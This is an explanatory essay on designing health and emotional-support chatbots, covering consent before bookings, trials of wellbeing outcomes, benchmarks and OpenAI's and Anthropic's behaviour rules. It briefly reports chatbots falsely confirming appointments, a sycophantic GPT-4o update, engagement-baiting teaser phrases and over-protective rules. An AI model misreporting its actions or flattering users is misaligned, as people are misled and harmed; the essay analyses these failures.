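| Book a nurse's check that she can cancel free of charge | "Any time on Thursday morning, just book it" | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | Book it and tell her how to cancel |
| Book the same check | "I know I should go" | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | Ask |
| Message her sister about the reading | "My sister would know what to do" | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Ask |

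Whether the chatbot should ask the woman about the booking depends on how clearly she has said what she wants. The message to her sister can't be taken back, so the rule would allow the chatbot to send it without asking only if the chance of a mistake were below 1%.

A question is less useful if the person answers without thinking. Let d be the share of mistakes that the question catches. The chatbot should then ask when c < d × p × h. If the woman is so tired that a question catches only 40% of mistakes, its value in the second row falls from 2 to 0.8, which is less than c. Asking "Thursday at 8:40 with the nurse, yes?" instead of "Shall I proceed?" can raise d, because it gives her specific details to check before she agrees.

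The rule's more basic weakness is that it treats consent only as a way to avoid mistakes. The woman is entitled to decide whether her sister knows about the reading, even if telling her would have turned out well. A designer should therefore require permission for any message about someone's health to another person, regardless of the numbers, and have people agree to any emergency exceptions in advance.

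ChatGPT applies a simpler version of the same idea by letting users choose "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" or "Allow all actions". The settings mark the last option as an elevated risk. OpenAI says that before ChatGPT sends health information through another connected service, further safeguards check whether the sharing matches the user's request. It also says ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions. The weak point is the "low-risk" category, because the risk of an action depends on the user's circumstances. Booking a blood-pressure check is low-risk for most people, but perhaps not for someone whose partner reads their calendar.

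### Carrying out the booking

Once the woman has chosen a time, the chatbot can work through six steps:

1. **Say what it will do.** "I'll book the nurse for Thursday at 8:40. I can add a note that the pharmacy reading was 168 over 95 and that your father had a stroke at 58."
2. **Ask.** "Would you like me to include the note?" She has already agreed to the time but not to this.
3. **Do it.** The chatbot makes the booking she agreed to and nothing else. It doesn't add the appointment to a calendar she shares with her family.
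4. **Confirm.** "That's booked: Thursday at 8:40 with the nurse. Your reference is 4417."
5. **Make it reversible.** "If you change your mind, tell me or ring the practice by Wednesday at five."
6. **Follow up.** "Shall I ask you on Thursday afternoon how it went?"

The note in the first step matters because the nurse may not otherwise see what the woman told the chatbot. Healthcare Dive reports that Amazon's assistant, for example, doesn't automatically add conversations to patients' health records. But the note shares more information than a booking needs, so she should be able to leave it out.

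The most damaging failure is for the chatbot to say it has booked an appointment when it hasn't, because the person will then stop looking for one. The surrounding program, not the model, should therefore display the confirmation, and only after the practice's system has returned a reference number.

If the system returns nothing, the booking may or may not have gone through. The chatbot should check for the appointment before trying again, or the woman could end up with two. Until the outcome is clear, it can say, "The practice hasn't confirmed this yet, so please don't count on Thursday. I can check again now, or you can ring when they open." If the company discovers the mistake later, it should notify her directly, because she has no reason to reopen the conversation.

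Follow-up can be persistent without being unkind. In the trial described in *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services*, researchers invited patients to discuss genetic testing for cancer with a chatbot. Those who didn't respond got a reminder a week later and then up to two phone calls. For a blood-pressure check, one message on Thursday afternoon is probably enough. The message shouldn't show "blood pressure" on a locked screen, and if the person didn't go, the chatbot should offer another time without asking why.

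### Health data and paid recommendations

An assistant that arranges care may belong to a company that sells it. Amazon's assistant can direct people to Amazon's clinics and pharmacy, although they can choose another pharmacy, and it recommends products from Amazon's shop when they ask. Eligible members of Prime, Amazon's subscription service, get up to five free consultations by message as an introductory offer, and further ones cost $29 each.

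Such an offer can be useful. Kayser cites a survey in which patients in US cities waited an average of 23.5 days for a routine check-up with a family doctor, and a clinician who answers by message can help much sooner. But a clinician can't take the woman's blood pressure by message, and her own practice has a nurse free on Thursday.

Zocdoc's fees create a less visible incentive. According to Pennic, doctors pay a fee when Zocdoc brings them a new patient, but not when an existing patient books or someone searches for them by name. Zocdoc therefore earns nothing if the woman returns to the practice that knows her. A designer should check how often the chatbot offers a person's own practice first, although the fees don't show that any assistant steers people towards new doctors. If the chatbot recommends a service that its maker owns, it should tell the person, "This clinic belongs to the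 company that runs me. Your own practice also has a time on Thursday."

The same companies learn a lot about the people they help. Amazon's assistant can use medical records and relevant purchases, such as a blood-pressure monitor. Amazon says it doesn't use protected health information from its clinics and pharmacy to advertise or to market general merchandise. It does train its health models on patterns from patients' conversations, without directly identifying details. Someone who wants to keep a worry private can't easily judge these distinctions late at night, which is another reason for a chatbot not to open medical records when it only needs to find an available appointment.

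### Whether more people reach care

The largest field study of a chatbot that helps people into treatment took place in England's NHS Talking Therapies, a free service for anxiety and depression that people can refer themselves to. Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) studied Limbic, a chatbot that guides people through the referral. They compared services that introduced it with similar services that kept other methods, such as web forms. The study covered 28 services and about 129,400 patients.

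The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, gives the number of referrals before and after the chatbot's introduction.

| Services | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot | 30,690 | 36,070 | 5,380 |
| Without it | 30,425 | 32,240 | 1,815 |

The published increases in referrals are 15% for the services with the chatbot and 6% for the others. The first increase should be 17.5%, because the published figure seems to come from dividing by the later number of referrals instead of the earlier one. If referrals to the services with the chatbot had grown only as fast as referrals to the others, there would have been about 3,500 fewer.

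The gains were larger among some groups that have more trouble getting treatment. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* reports that referrals rose by 39% among Asian patients, 40% among Black patients and 179% among non-binary patients, though the last group was small enough that a few extra people make a large percentage difference. Comments from patients suggest that it helped not to have to talk to a human, and that the chatbot helped them recognise that they needed treatment. Not having to talk to a person can make the first step easier for someone who is ashamed, as the woman may be.

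The study did not assign services at random, so those that adopted the chatbot may also have been trying harder to attract patients in other ways. Habicht and several colleagues also worked for Limbic's maker. More importantly, a referral isn't treatment. In *City academic authors Nature Medicine article*, Wigmore reports that Jacqueline Sin, who wrote a commentary on the study, called for more research into the effects of the better access. People also miss appointments. *The early impact of COVID-19 on primary care psychological therapy services* reports that patients attended 75% of nearly 250,000 appointments in these services between January and May 2020, a period that included the first lockdown.

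A newer trial, reported in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, did count how many people began treatment. It randomly assigned people waiting for eating-disorder treatment to use a chatbot or not. Users rated the chatbot's usability as excellent. A month later, 15 of 30 people in the chatbot group had started treatment, compared with 14 of 30 in the other group. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, and this chatbot couldn't shorten the waiting list or book anything. To test the Thursday booking fairly, researchers could randomly give some people a chatbot that books and others one that only suggests ringing the practice, then ask the practices who turned up.

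## Testing whether the person is better off

Anyone who claims that a chatbot helps people has to say what they measured and when. A medical practice's records could show whether the woman with the high blood pressure reading came to her appointment, but not whether she slept better or spent the next month measuring her blood pressure every night. She might also rate the chatbot highly but never see the nurse.

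### Four levels of evidence

| Evidence | For the woman with the high reading | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of the reply | She or a stranger scores the message for helpfulness | Whether she felt or did anything differently afterwards. Flattery and invented appointments can score well |
| Mood straight after | She says how she feels before and after the chat | Whether the relief lasts until morning |
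| Symptoms and wellbeing weeks later | She fills in questionnaires about anxiety, sleep and mood | Benefits that don't feel good. If the nurse finds high blood pressure, she may be more worried but safer |
| The problem itself | The nurse checks her blood pressure and treatment begins if she needs it | How she feels. She may get a normal reading and go on worrying |

The measures further down the table cost more and take longer, but they don't replace the others. Someone whose father has just died has no problem that an appointment could solve, so the relevant measures are their mood and wellbeing.

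All four need a comparison group. People tend to write to a chatbot when they feel unusually bad, and most would feel somewhat better later whatever it said. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) followed 19 people who used a companion chatbot for 14 days. Across 1,093 sessions, their mood was generally better after a guided conversation than before it. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement the chatbot caused. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials, which found that chatbots reduced depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials followed people for eight weeks at most.

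### Experts who guess at the long term

Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect, and raters often like what AI writes. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), Kumar, Zhang and colleagues took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. They showed 161 raters the top-voted comment on a post, another popular comment, a reply from GPT-4o and a reply from GPT-5, without naming the sources. The raters found the models' replies clearer, more supportive and more likely to be effective, and ranked them higher overall. The models' lead grew when the raters imagined the person following the advice for several months and ranked the replies by long-term benefit.

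That ranking is a guess about outcomes, because nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they did next. The raters were teachers, recruiters, coaches, counsellors and the like. The paper calls them experts but acknowledges that they may not technically be. Half of them finished the task, which included judging eight replies, in about 21 minutes or less.

The raters' guess also depended on what they were asked. In a second study, 49 similar raters judged the same edited replies on overall quality and long-term benefit. Reddit comments revised by a model came first for overall quality, but revised GPT-4o replies came first for long-term benefit. The model's revisions had nearly tripled the average length of the Reddit comments, from 113 to 317 words. Raters may take the extra length for thoroughness, even though it may make the advice harder to act on.

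### Advice that people follow without feeling better

GPT-4o did well in that comparison, but its advice did less for people's wellbeing in a much larger trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

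In eight conditions, the model gave advice on the chosen topic. These covered every combination of three settings: whether its instructions emphasised safety, whether they asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether it could see the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked to it about their hobbies or interests. Participants answered questions about mood, sleep, anxiety, depression and other aspects of wellbeing before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% came back. The researchers combined the answers into a single wellbeing score and compared how much it had changed.

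| Comparison | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Said later that they had followed the advice | 75.6% of those advised, 59.5% of the control group |
| Wellbeing straight after, advice compared with hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| Wellbeing two to three weeks later, advice compared with hobbies | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Wellbeing two to three weeks later, advice with personal information compared with advice without it | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) |
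| Wellbeing two to three weeks later, advice with personal information compared with hobbies | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

The control group could also follow advice, because GPT-4o made roughly two suggestions in every five messages even when discussing hobbies. The small difference between the groups straight after the conversation may be due more to the hobbies than to the advice, as Luettgau and colleagues think talking about hobbies lifted people's mood for a while. By the follow-up, the two groups no longer differed. If the scores had a standard deviation near 1, as scores of this kind usually do, the trial rules out all but a very small average benefit from advice over talking about hobbies.

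Instructing the chatbot to give actionable advice made no difference to wellbeing. Giving it personal information about the user helped a little and raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. But people who got personalised advice were still no better off than those who had talked about gardening or football.

People who followed the advice had gained more wellbeing by the follow-up than people who didn't, and were more likely to say that it had made them feel better. The same was true of people in the control group who followed advice about their hobbies. Without that comparison, the results would have looked like a success. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to begin with, or more willing to tell researchers that things are going well.

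More than 60% of people followed the advice even when the suggested step was time-consuming, consequential or hard to reverse. Advice can change what people do without improving average wellbeing, so its accuracy matters. By the follow-up, about 6 to 8% of people in each condition had crossed the questionnaire threshold for likely depression or anxiety, whether or not they had received advice. The advice therefore doesn't seem to have harmed a group that the averages would miss. But a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial is weaker evidence about chatbots without one.

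We can learn little about tools from the trial, because GPT-4o told people what to do but did none of it for them. Instructing it to be actionable increased the amount of advice only slightly, so the trial was a weak test even of concrete suggestions. The participants were members of the general public with mostly modest problems, which left little room for improvement, and they had one conversation each. Nobody checked whether they had really followed the advice. If the woman had taken part and GPT-4o had told her to get her blood pressure checked, the researchers would have learned whether she said she went, but not what the nurse found.

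### Six weeks with a coping app

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), by Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, reports a trial with more encouraging results. It tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks people how they feel, talks it over with them and suggests something to do, such as writing in a journal, walking in nature or complimenting someone. In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to the app or a waiting list. They asked the app group to use it at least twice a week for six weeks, and the students used it on 3.5 days a week on average.

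After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, a fairly small difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness also fell more, and their resilience and sense of belonging grew more. Mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing declined somewhat among students on the waiting list but held steady among those with the app. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and most of the significant results had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so one or two of the gains could be due to chance.

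Two of the researchers, Cachia and Zhao, work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The larger weakness is that the study compared Flourish users with people on a waiting list, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention or from expecting to feel better.

That may explain much of the contrast with the UK trial, in which everybody talked to a chatbot. The difference in length may matter too, since people have time to build a habit in six weeks but not in 20 minutes. Kuta and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with a general-purpose one and found no significant differences, although they note that a larger sample and a longer trial may be needed. A benefit can still appear when the comparison group gets another form of help. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness,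 and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 students to an AI programme, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Three months after the programme ended, the AI group had improved more than both others in anxiety, wellbeing and life satisfaction. According to PsyPost's *conversational ai shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai.

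A single session can also have a lasting effect. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about a breakup. A month later, their distress had fallen by 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the control group (d = 0.26), though only 173 people answered at that point and the analysis was exploratory. Everyone in the study was dealing with a breakup, and the questionnaire measured distress about it. A general wellbeing score might not have shown the difference.

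Flourish did more to encourage action than GPT-4o did in the UK trial, because it gave students activities to do, but they still had to carry them out themselves. When students later described the app in their own words, 22% credited the chatbot with helping them and 8% credited the activities. The Flourish trial is evidence about encouraging people to act, but it doesn't show what happens when software does part of the task.

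### Checking what people did

Some researchers have measured behaviour directly. *Bloom* (2025) randomly assigned 54 people to use an exercise app with or without an AI coach for four weeks. Those with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app and came to believe more strongly that physical activity was good for their health, but data from their wearable devices showed that they were not clearly more active. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect on activity, but measuring only time in the app would have made the coach seem clearly successful.

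*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a larger experiment on health decisions. It gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or a source of their own choice, such as an internet search. People using a model identified a relevant condition in about a third of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. The control group did at least as well. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but newer ones may fail for the same reason. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often left out details or got them wrong, and that tests with simulated patients had not predicted such problems.

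### Benchmarks that follow a simulated mood

Simulated users are still popular because they are available immediately and never drop out. Some newer benchmarks use them to track mood through a conversation instead of scoring single replies. In *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025), Tan, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4o play a distressed person for 40 turns. In some conversations, the person also received bad news that the chatbot couldn't see. For example, someone who regretted their career might meet more successful relatives at a family gathering. Another model scored the person's mood at every turn, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

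Tan and colleagues then calculated the average mood over T turns, where s_t is the mood at turn t:

Average mood = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T) / T

An average can't distinguish a person who recovers and stays well from one who keeps swinging up and down, so they also divided mood into ordered levels and counted the moves between them:

Recovery score = sum over i < j of w_i × (e_j − e_i) × (m_ij − m_ji)

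Here e_i is a lower mood level and e_j a higher one. The term m_ij is the share of turns starting at the lower level that end at the higher one, and m_ji is the share of turns starting at the higher level that end at the lower one. The weight w_i gives more credit for lifting someone out of a very low mood.

Suppose the woman's mood is either low (0) or high (1). It starts low, and at the end of each of eight turns it is low, high, high, high, low, high, high, high. Her average mood is 6/8, or 0.75. Three turns began with a low mood, and two of those ended high (2/3). Five began high, and one of those ended low (1/5). With a weight of 1, the recovery score is 2/3 − 1/5, or about 0.47. A third measure compares the average mood before and after each turn.

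These measures can detect when a chatbot starts well but then repeats itself while the person's mood falls again. But they favor whatever lifts mood fastest, which in this benchmark was distraction. A chat about films might raise the woman's score within minutes but also help her put off the nurse for another week.

The simulated user can also be biased towards the model that plays it. GPT-4o played the user, and a version of GPT-4o produced the second-highest average user mood in English among 18 models. That may be a coincidence, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a clear bias of this kind in their own benchmark, *EIBench*. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max ranked third of 15 models when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. The same switch moved DeepSeek-V4-Pro from tenth to second.

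EIBench tracks how upset the person is and how willing they are to trust and engage with the chatbot, each on a scale from 0 to 100. For each measure, the researchers set a starting point, a realistic good result and a clear failure, which count as 0, +1 and −1. If the woman's distress starts at 80 and a good result would be 30, ending at 55 is halfway and scores 0.5. If her trust hasn't changed, it scores 0, and the average is 0.25. A chatbot that relieves her distress but loses her trust therefore no longer looks fully successful.

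Excluding each simulator's score for its own model, the rankings agreed fairly well with rankings from people who had talked to pairs of chatbots and picked the better one (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.70). Those people were playing assigned roles, so even this check compares a simulated mood with role-players' preferences. All 15 models scored below zero when the user pushed against a limit the chatbot had to keep. Many of their replies were stiff or long-winded. But a chatbot that rightly declines to answer the same frightened question a fifth time may also leave the person more upset for a while, which would lower a score based on mood alone.

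### The same model with and without tools

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned real people to use the same model with or without tools and followed them afterwards. Sui and colleagues and Huang and colleagues compared the two only with invented users. The closest study with real people is *MEM-STRESS* (2026), in which 60 adults discussed their stress for four weeks with a chatbot that remembered either their conversations alone or both their conversations and data from their wearable devices. The researchers didn't assign participants to the two versions at random, and the chatbot with wearable data received more information but couldn't take any actions.

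Two other trials show how to test one part of a chatbot at a time. Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being*, randomly assigned 60 Afghan women to GPT-4 with supportive instructions, GPT-4 without them or a waiting list. They concluded that the instructions, more than the model, shaped the effects on anxiety and depression. A test of tools therefore has to keep both the model and the instructions the same. *Safety and User Experience* compared two versions of the self-help chatbot Woebot, one using generative AI and one following fixed rules, without telling the 160 participants or the researchers who had which.

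A trial to fill this gap could recruit adults who are worried about a routine medical appointment and have put it off for at least two weeks. A clinician would first refer anyone with urgent symptoms for care. The remaining participants would be split into two groups and use the same model for four weeks, with the same instruction to help in any way it can. For one group, the model could search the practice's calendar, book an appointment with the participant's permission and send a reminder, while for the other it could only comfort, explain and suggest what to say on the phone. Participants needn't know what the other group's chatbot can do, and the staff who collect the results shouldn't know which version each participant used.

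The practices would have to keep enough appointments free for everyone. Otherwise the chatbot with tools could take slots that people in the other group were about to ring for, and the tools would seem more effective than they are.

| When | What to measure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the first chat | Mood | A short rating |
| At four weeks | Whether the person attended the appointment (main outcome) | The practice's records |
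| At four weeks | Wellbeing (main outcome) | The WHO-5, a five-question scale |
| At four and twelve weeks | Anxiety, and how often the person seeks reassurance | Questionnaires |
| At twelve weeks | Whether any treatment they needed has begun | The practice's records |
| Throughout | Wrong bookings, delayed emergencies and unwanted disclosures | Records and participants' reports |

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a yes-or-no outcome such as attendance, the usual approximation for each group is

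n = (z_a + z_b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected to attend in the two groups. For a score such as wellbeing it is

n = 2 × (z_a + z_b)² / d²

The trial has two main outcomes, so each gets half of the usual 5% risk of a false positive, which makes z_a 2.24. A 90% chance of detecting a real effect makes z_b 1.28. If 50% would attend without tools and 60% with them, the first formula gives 609 people per group. The second gives 621 for a wellbeing difference of d = 0.20. If a fifth of participants drop out by week four, the trial needs 777 people per group, or 1,554 in all.

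These are guesses, and the one for wellbeing may be optimistic because Flourish reached 0.33 against a waiting list, while the comparison group here also has a helpful chatbot. If the true difference is 0.10, the trial needs about four times as many people, roughly 6,200. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.30 in a five-day trial of personalised chatbots.

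Some people with access to a booking tool won't use it. If half the group uses it and their wellbeing improves by 0.40, the average gain across the group is 0.20. The researchers should still analyse everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the tool, because people who accept a booking are probably more ready to attend an appointment anyway. Researchers should also let people turn the offer down. The title of a four-week randomised trial of daily conversations with ChatGPT, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), suggests that help people didn't ask for may do less for them.

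Following people for a year would show more than following them for twelve weeks, but many drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and only 37% of them responded about a year later. Attendance and treatment are easier to track for that long because the practice's records cover people who have stopped answering questionnaires.

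## Weighing comfort, practical help and later wellbeing

A trial that measures both attendance and wellbeing may show that a chatbot improves one but not the other. The chatbot's designers then have to decide which matters more. They face the same kind of decision in individual replies, which can give people what they ask for, calm them now, or leave them better off later. Often one reply does all three. For example, someone who asks when the pharmacy opens gets the answer, relaxes, and collects their medicine.

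The aims conflict when the woman with the high reading writes, "Please just tell me I'll be fine, and stop going on about the nurse." A promise would follow her wishes and probably calm her, but it could also make it easier for her to put off the check for a fourth week. A man whose father has just had a cancer diagnosis may instead ask for survival figures that will upset him but help him decide whether to fly home. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes another such conflict, where agreement may be what a person wants to hear in the moment but can harm their wellbeing in the long run.

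### Following the wish, protecting the person, or only listening

One argument for following the woman's wish is that she knows her job, her family and her history with doctors, while the chatbot has only a few paragraphs of text. People also disagree about what is good for them, and adults are free to spend an evening complaining if they want to. OpenAI leans this way in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites human autonomy as a reason for models to follow instructions, even when some people would dislike the result, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative.

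Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *AI craziness mitigation efforts* that some protective rules go too far. When Anthropic gave Claude a memory of earlier chats in October 2025, it also told Claude to keep a "professional emotional distance" and watch for signs of dependency, including messages like "talking to you helps". Mowshowitz considers this a harmless thing to say and thinks people with real problems probably wouldn't put it that way. He argues that cutting back the conversation would often be unhelpful, but admits that Anthropic's staff may know of problems he can't see.

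The main objection to following people's wishes is that they may regret at breakfast what they wanted at half past one in the morning. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also placed more trust in the model that flattered them. Defenders of autonomy can answthat a chatbot can respect a choice without hiding relevant facts. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lets models push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, as long as they respect the user's final decision. The woman can decide whether to see the nurse, but the chatbot needn't promise that her blood pressure is safe, because her wishes don't affect whether it is.

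Others give more weight to a duty of care. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's Amanda Askell says that people like others "looking out for us without being paternalistic" and that saying something hard to hear can be a way of caring. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. A good friend of the woman would mention the nurse even if she didn't want to hear it, and few people would call that disrespectful.

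But a chatbot may be wrong about what is good for someone. In the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, advice changed what people did without improving their wellbeing. Concern for someone's future can also become an excuse for nagging them. Askell and colleagues respond by using the person's own values as the standard, so that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Nobody can observe what a frightened person would think on reflection, but the chatbot can ask the woman at a calmer moment, such as a Sunday afternoon, "If you put this off again, would you like me to bring it up?" Her answer is better evidence of what she would endorse than the chatbot's guess in the middle of the night.

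The most cautious view is that a chatbot should listen and leave action to people, because listening is what it does best. Raters in HEART preferred the models' comforting messages to those of human supporters, whereas ChatGPT Health underestimated most of the asthma emergencies in its test. A nurse can examine the woman and is accountable to an employer for any mistake. Few people seem to defend this view openly, perhaps because the companies that write most about chatbot behaviour also sell chatbots that act. OpenAI's rules for users aged 13 to 17 come closest. According to its *Model Release Notes*, they make clear that AI can provide guidance and information but can't replace real-world care, and that the model should encourage teenagers to involve a parent, another trusted adult or a professional when there is a credible risk. Anthropic's instructions of October 2025 took the opposite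 approach, letting Claude help with tasks but restricting how close it could seem.

Leaving action to people doesn't work well when acting is the part they are stuck on. The woman has had a phone for three weeks without making the call. A chatbot can still write out what she should say, and making the call herself may leave her more confident about the next one. This helps someone who lacks only the words, but it helps less if the person works whenever the practice is open or freezes at the thought of ringing. Limiting a chatbot to conversation also doesn't remove all risk, since it can still agree with a bad decision.

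These views conflict less if they apply to different parts of the conversation. The person decides what to talk about and whether to accept help. The chatbot doesn't say anything false to calm them, and it tells them once if waiting could make matters worse. Human professionals still handle tasks that need an examination or professional judgement. In an emergency, getting help comes first.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

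OpenAI added its main rules on emotional reliance to the Model Spec in October 2025. According to the company's summary, the August 2026 revision expands the guidance on relationships with teenagers, false premises and the model's limits. Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

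| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Assume that users have a weak preference for truth, kindness and flourishing, but never let this override their instructions | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as the request, without being paternalistic or dishonest |
| Reliance | Avoid any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human contact | Accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection |
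| Flattery | Be a "firm sounding board", and tell no white lies to make someone feel better | Avoid flattery, which counts as corrosive along with manipulation and encouraging isolation |
| A choice that seems unwise | Push back politely, then respect the decision | Voice concerns, then respect the user's right to decide about their own life |

The documents differ most in how fixed their rules are. OpenAI gives every rule a level of authority. Neither users nor the companies that build on its models can switch off the rule about human contact, so it also applies to a companion app that runs on an OpenAI model. The rules on honesty and flattery are defaults, which a user can change by asking explicitly. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement, since rigid rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw.

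Suppose a man moved to a new city a month ago and has written to ChatGPT every evening since. He writes, "I'm feeling a little lonely. Please don't tell me to ring a friend." In the Model Spec's sample reply to almost the same message, without the request, the model says it's sorry, offers to talk about what is on the user's mind or about something else, and asks what would help most. The reply doesn't mention other people, so ChatGPT could respect the man's request and still follow the example. In the Spec's example of a bad reply, the model says it wishes it could hold the user and tells them how special they are.

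Under Claude's constitution, Claude can also give emotional support to someone like him who relies on it, while showing that it cares about him having other support. That might mean asking how lunch went with the colleague he mentioned on Monday, rather than telling him to ring a friend. So on an ordinary evening, the two chatbots could write much the same thing.

They might differ more over the following months. If he asks the chatbot to agree that it is all he needs, the Model Spec rules that out, and a tester can easily check whether the model complied. Anthropic's standard is harder to test, but it better distinguishes a man who writes every night while he settles in from one who has started cancelling plans to do so. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* similarly treats reliance as a matter of degree, and distinguishes a person who wants direction on a minor decision from one who hands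 over all of them. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI defines emotional reliance as an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, so writing every evening isn't enough by itself to qualify.

The companies also differ over professional help. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with real people and professional help when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support. Askell and colleagues give "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a bad rule. They fear that a model trained to follow it even when it doesn't serve the person would learn a broader habit of protecting itself instead of meeting people's needs. A referral is useful when it fits something the person has said, but people soon start to skip a standard last line about therapists.

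A company that builds on Claude can also limit the comfort Claude gives. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should simply follow an instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, because a business could have a good reason for it and the potential for harm is low. In a medical practice's booking assistant, though, that instruction could leave a frightened patient with an appointment but no comfort, which the person who wrote it may not have foreseen.

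It is unclear how much such rules improve people's lives. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update led to 80% fewer replies that broke its rules on emotional reliance, and that compliance on its automated test rose from 50% to 97%. Experts who reviewed replies found 42% fewer undesired answers. Mowshowitz points out that these figures measure whether replies comply with the policy. The man in the new city could still be just as lonely in the spring even if every reply he received complied.

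### Replies that keep people talking

A company may also have financial reasons to prefer some replies over others. If it sells advertising, it earns more from each extra minute of conversation, while a company that charges a flat subscription pays for every extra reply but still needs people to feel attached enough to renew. Anthropic names business incentives as a reason AI systems might exploit users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue.

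Both companies have written rules against this. The Model Spec forbids models to pursue revenue or sales for OpenAI. In its example, a user on the free plan who is short of money wonders about upgrading, and the model should say that the free plan may well be enough. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, where people return because the friend does them good, not because they feel compelled to.

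But flattery also made the people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues more willing to come back. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as *Openai chatgpt gpt 4o update sycophantic* reports. Later that year OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, but brought the old model back after users protested. It didn't remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. A month later it updated another model to cut down on "teaser-style" phrases, such as "You'll never believe…".

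None of this proves that OpenAI set out to keep people talking. A model that learns from users' immediate reactions can pick up flattery and teasers without anyone intending it, and OpenAI corrected both faults. But the protests over GPT-4o show that correcting such faults can anger users, because the people most attached to a chatbot may be the first to complain when it changes.

OpenAI's list of teaser phrases also includes "If you want…", but many honest offers of help begin that way, so what matters is what the offer leads to. "If you want, I can book the nurse for Thursday" lets the woman finish the task and put down her phone, whereas "If you want, I can tell you the three signs of a stroke that most people miss" gives her a reason to stay up. A company could sample its chatbot's offers and count how many complete something the person needed, rather than how many get a reply.

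### Exam stress, and a wish only to vent

A student writes at ten in the evening: "Exam on Friday, I've covered about half of it and I'm panicking. No tips please, I just need to vent." Practical help should yield here. His request is clear, twenty minutes of complaining won't cost him the exam, and he already knows that he needs to revise. Some models in TEA-Bench did worse with emotion-oriented users once they had tools, and a revision timetable would probably annoy him in the same way. The chatbot could write:

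"Ugh, half the material left and Friday getting closer. No tips, I promise. What's the worst part of it tonight?"

The chatbot should keep its promise until the end of the conversation. Closing with an offer to draw up a quick plan would break it, because the offer amounts to a tip. If he comes back with the same panic on Wednesday, the chatbot can ask whether venting is still helping or whether he'd like to look at what is left.

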